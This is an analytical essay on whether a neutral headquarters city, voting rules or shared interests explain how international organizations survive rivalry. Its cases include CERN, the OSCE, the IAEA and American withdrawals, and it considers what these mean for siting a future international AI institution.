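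CERN is based in Switzerland, but Swiss neutrality did little to preserve Russian physicists' access. CERN's member states, which include Switzerland and are nearly all European, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost access, though CERN kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

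The Council of the Baltic Sea States suspended Russia in March 2022, and Russia then left. The Council's secretariat is in Stockholm, and Sweden did not join NATO until two years later. Here too, having a host outside NATO made no visible difference when nearly all the other members agreed.

The Security Council's record resembles the OSCE's, although one sits in New York and the other in Vienna. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against the invasion that eleven members supported. The Council still agreed on other subjects, such as aid and peacekeeping in Africa. In February 2025 it passed a short resolution, drafted by the United States, that called for an end to the war without blaming Russia.

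#### The American withdrawals

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. Trump complained about the WHO's handling of Covid-19, its dependence on other governments and the size of the American contribution compared with China's. By the WHO's count, the United States left about $260 million in dues unpaid. Within weeks of the American decision to leave, Argentina had announced that it would leave too.

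On 7 January 2026 Trump also announced plans to leave 66 other international bodies. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the list includes only a handful of the roughly ninety formal intergovernmental organizations the United States belongs to. These include a timber organization in Yokohama and a cultural heritage centre in Rome, both in US-allied countries. The list also includes the UN's climate science panel, which has its secretariat in Geneva and is the closest model for an international assessment of AI risks. A separate American withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency in Paris, takes effect on 31 December.

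The United States is staying in the Security Council, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. Both are based in the United States, so it is hard to tell whether location or influence matters more. But it is also staying in the IAEA, which is based in Vienna, and it has left bodies in both neutral and allied cities. Influence and agreement with an organization's work explain these choices better than neutrality does.

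### The choice between blocking and leaving

Under consensus, a rival can stay in an institution without fear of being bound against its will, but it can also stop the institution from working. Majority voting lets the others act, but a government that expects to lose repeatedly has less reason to stay. Treaties that allow majority votes are also more likely to include a right to leave, which governments may demand in case they are outvoted.

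The IAEA's treatment of Iran shows the risk of voting. On 12 June 2025 its board declared by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials blamed the decision for giving Israel a pretext. The bombing explains the suspension better than the vote does, but a majority decision can become part of a larger conflict.

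Consensus becomes harder as an organization grows. Suppose each member has an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal. With ten members, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 per cent. With the OSCE's 57 members, it is 0.98<sup>57</sup>, or about 32 per cent. Real objections are not independent, since allies often object together, but the calculation shows why a large membership, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds helps an organization survive, also makes it more likely to stall under consensus.

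Founders can reduce this conflict by changing what happens when members fail to agree. At the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva, an expert panel's report on a trade dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it or one side appeals. But appointing judges to the appeals body requires every member's consent, and the United States blocked appointments until the body could no longer hear cases in December 2019. A government could then prevent a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The founders of an AI institution would need to check its charter for similar gaps that a determined member could exploit.

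**Standing mandates** protect work that has already begun. The UN has kept military observers in the Middle East since 1948 under a mandate with no end date. Its observers in Georgia needed regular renewals, and their mission ended in June 2009 after Russia vetoed a renewal. The Security Council was responsible for both missions, with the same seat and voting rule, so the difference in their mandates mattered more.

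**Automatic budgets** keep money available when members can't agree on a new budget. The OSCE's monthly funding covered salaries but not inflation. A better rule would renew the full annual budget and adjust it for rising prices. No rule can make a member pay, though, as the WHO's unpaid American dues show. The institution would also need reserves and a limit on the share of its income from any one country.

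**Delegated technical powers** let staff act without asking the members each time. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a government can request a surprise inspection of another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and one rival and its allies would struggle to find that many votes. But no government made such a request in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a great power would comply.

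These measures make the charter harder to negotiate, because a government that gives up its chance to block later decisions will examine the original powers more carefully and may insist on narrower ones. For instance, the United States and China might accept a permanent mandate to compare test results on agreed models, but not one to inspect any data centre. The most workable charter would probably require consensus for new obligations and let routine work continue automatically.

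### Why seven cases cannot settle the question

Rivals choose seats for reasons that also affect whether they cooperate. If they put an organization in Vienna because both already want it to succeed, the organization's survival will make Vienna look more helpful than it is. The bias could also run the other way if rivals look for a neutral seat only when they deeply distrust each other, because neutral cities would then host the hardest cases and a helpful seat would look useless.

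The seven organizations also do very different work. The IAEA serves an interest that Washington and Moscow share, while the OSCE deals with the conflict in Ukraine itself. This difference could explain much of what looks like an effect of voting rules. CERN and the Council of Europe consist mostly of states that took the same side over Ukraine, so they had less to lose by excluding Russia.

Even a list of every organization since 1815 might be too small to show whether a neutral seat helps organizations survive, because few have one. Debre and Dijkstra's sample has about 4,800 organization-years (one organization observed for one year), with 36 deaths, or about 0.75 per cent a year. If a neutral seat halved that risk, researchers would need about 6,200 organization-years in neutral cities, and as many elsewhere, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, according to a standard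 calculation.

### The best case for a neutral seat

Voting rules only help a member whose delegates can take part. None of the seven hosts was openly at war with Russia during these years, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if a host were fighting a member. The 2026 Iran war is a closer case, because the United States refused visas to some of Iran's delegates to New York. Austria was not at war with Iran and had no comparable reason to keep Iranian diplomats out of the IAEA. If the United States or China went to war with another member, an AI institution in Washington or Beijing would depend on its host's goodwill to admit that member's delegates, during the kind of crisis the institution was meant to survive.

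An institution that starts in the wrong place may also be unable to move. Its members would have to approve the move under the same voting rule that has already broken down, and rivals who can't agree on a budget are unlikely to agree on a new city. The UN could move its 1988 debate on Palestine because the General Assembly decides by vote. An AI laboratory would also have to move its chips out of the country, and the host might keep them. Starting with a neutral seat avoids this problem.

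The physical danger is greatest for bodies that need equipment. In a war between the United States and China, a laboratory in either country could lose its power supply or communications even if nobody targeted it. The host government might also take it over. Wars can also change who controls a seat. After 1918, the victors moved the Rhine Commission, another river authority, from Mannheim in Germany to Strasbourg in France. Neutral territory reduces these dangers but does not remove them, as the bombing of Doha and the evacuation of international staff from Geneva in 1940 show.

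On this view, a neutral seat is like insurance in that it would add little in most years and a great deal in a few. That would explain why studies of ordinary withdrawals and deadlocks find no obvious benefit. The argument is plausible, but it makes the benefit hard to disprove. Founders should weigh that benefit against having weaker security or fewer chips in a small country.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

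The main explanations lead to different predictions about how rivals behave after a break.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Neutral seat | Rivals keep attending in neutral cities but drop out of similar bodies on a rival's soil |
| Voting rule | Rivals stay and block wherever they have a veto, and leave or face exclusion more often where they don't |
| Shared interest | Rivals keep paying for work they need, whatever the city or the rule |

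Researchers could test these predictions by recording each organization's seat and whether the rivals considered its host neutral when they founded it. They should measure participation, not just survival, by counting the meetings each rival attended, the dues it paid and the reports it submitted. Gray has since proposed judging an organization's health by comparing its meetings and activity with its past record. The same method could show whether one rival's participation fell after a crisis while another's did not.

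Hosts that change their status also help test whether the seat's location matters. Finland and Sweden both host international bodies that had Russian members, and both joined NATO without changing those bodies' rules. If Russia's participation fell when the host joined, that would support the view that location matters. The Baltic council is evidence against it, because Russia's break with the council came before its host joined NATO.

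The clearest test may come from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which moves from Geneva to New York in 2027 with almost the same members, rules and subject. Researchers could compare how many experts each government asked to send, how many received visas in time and how many took part. The location will have made the difference if delegations from America's rivals shrink mainly because visas are refused or late, but not if they stay away when they could have come.
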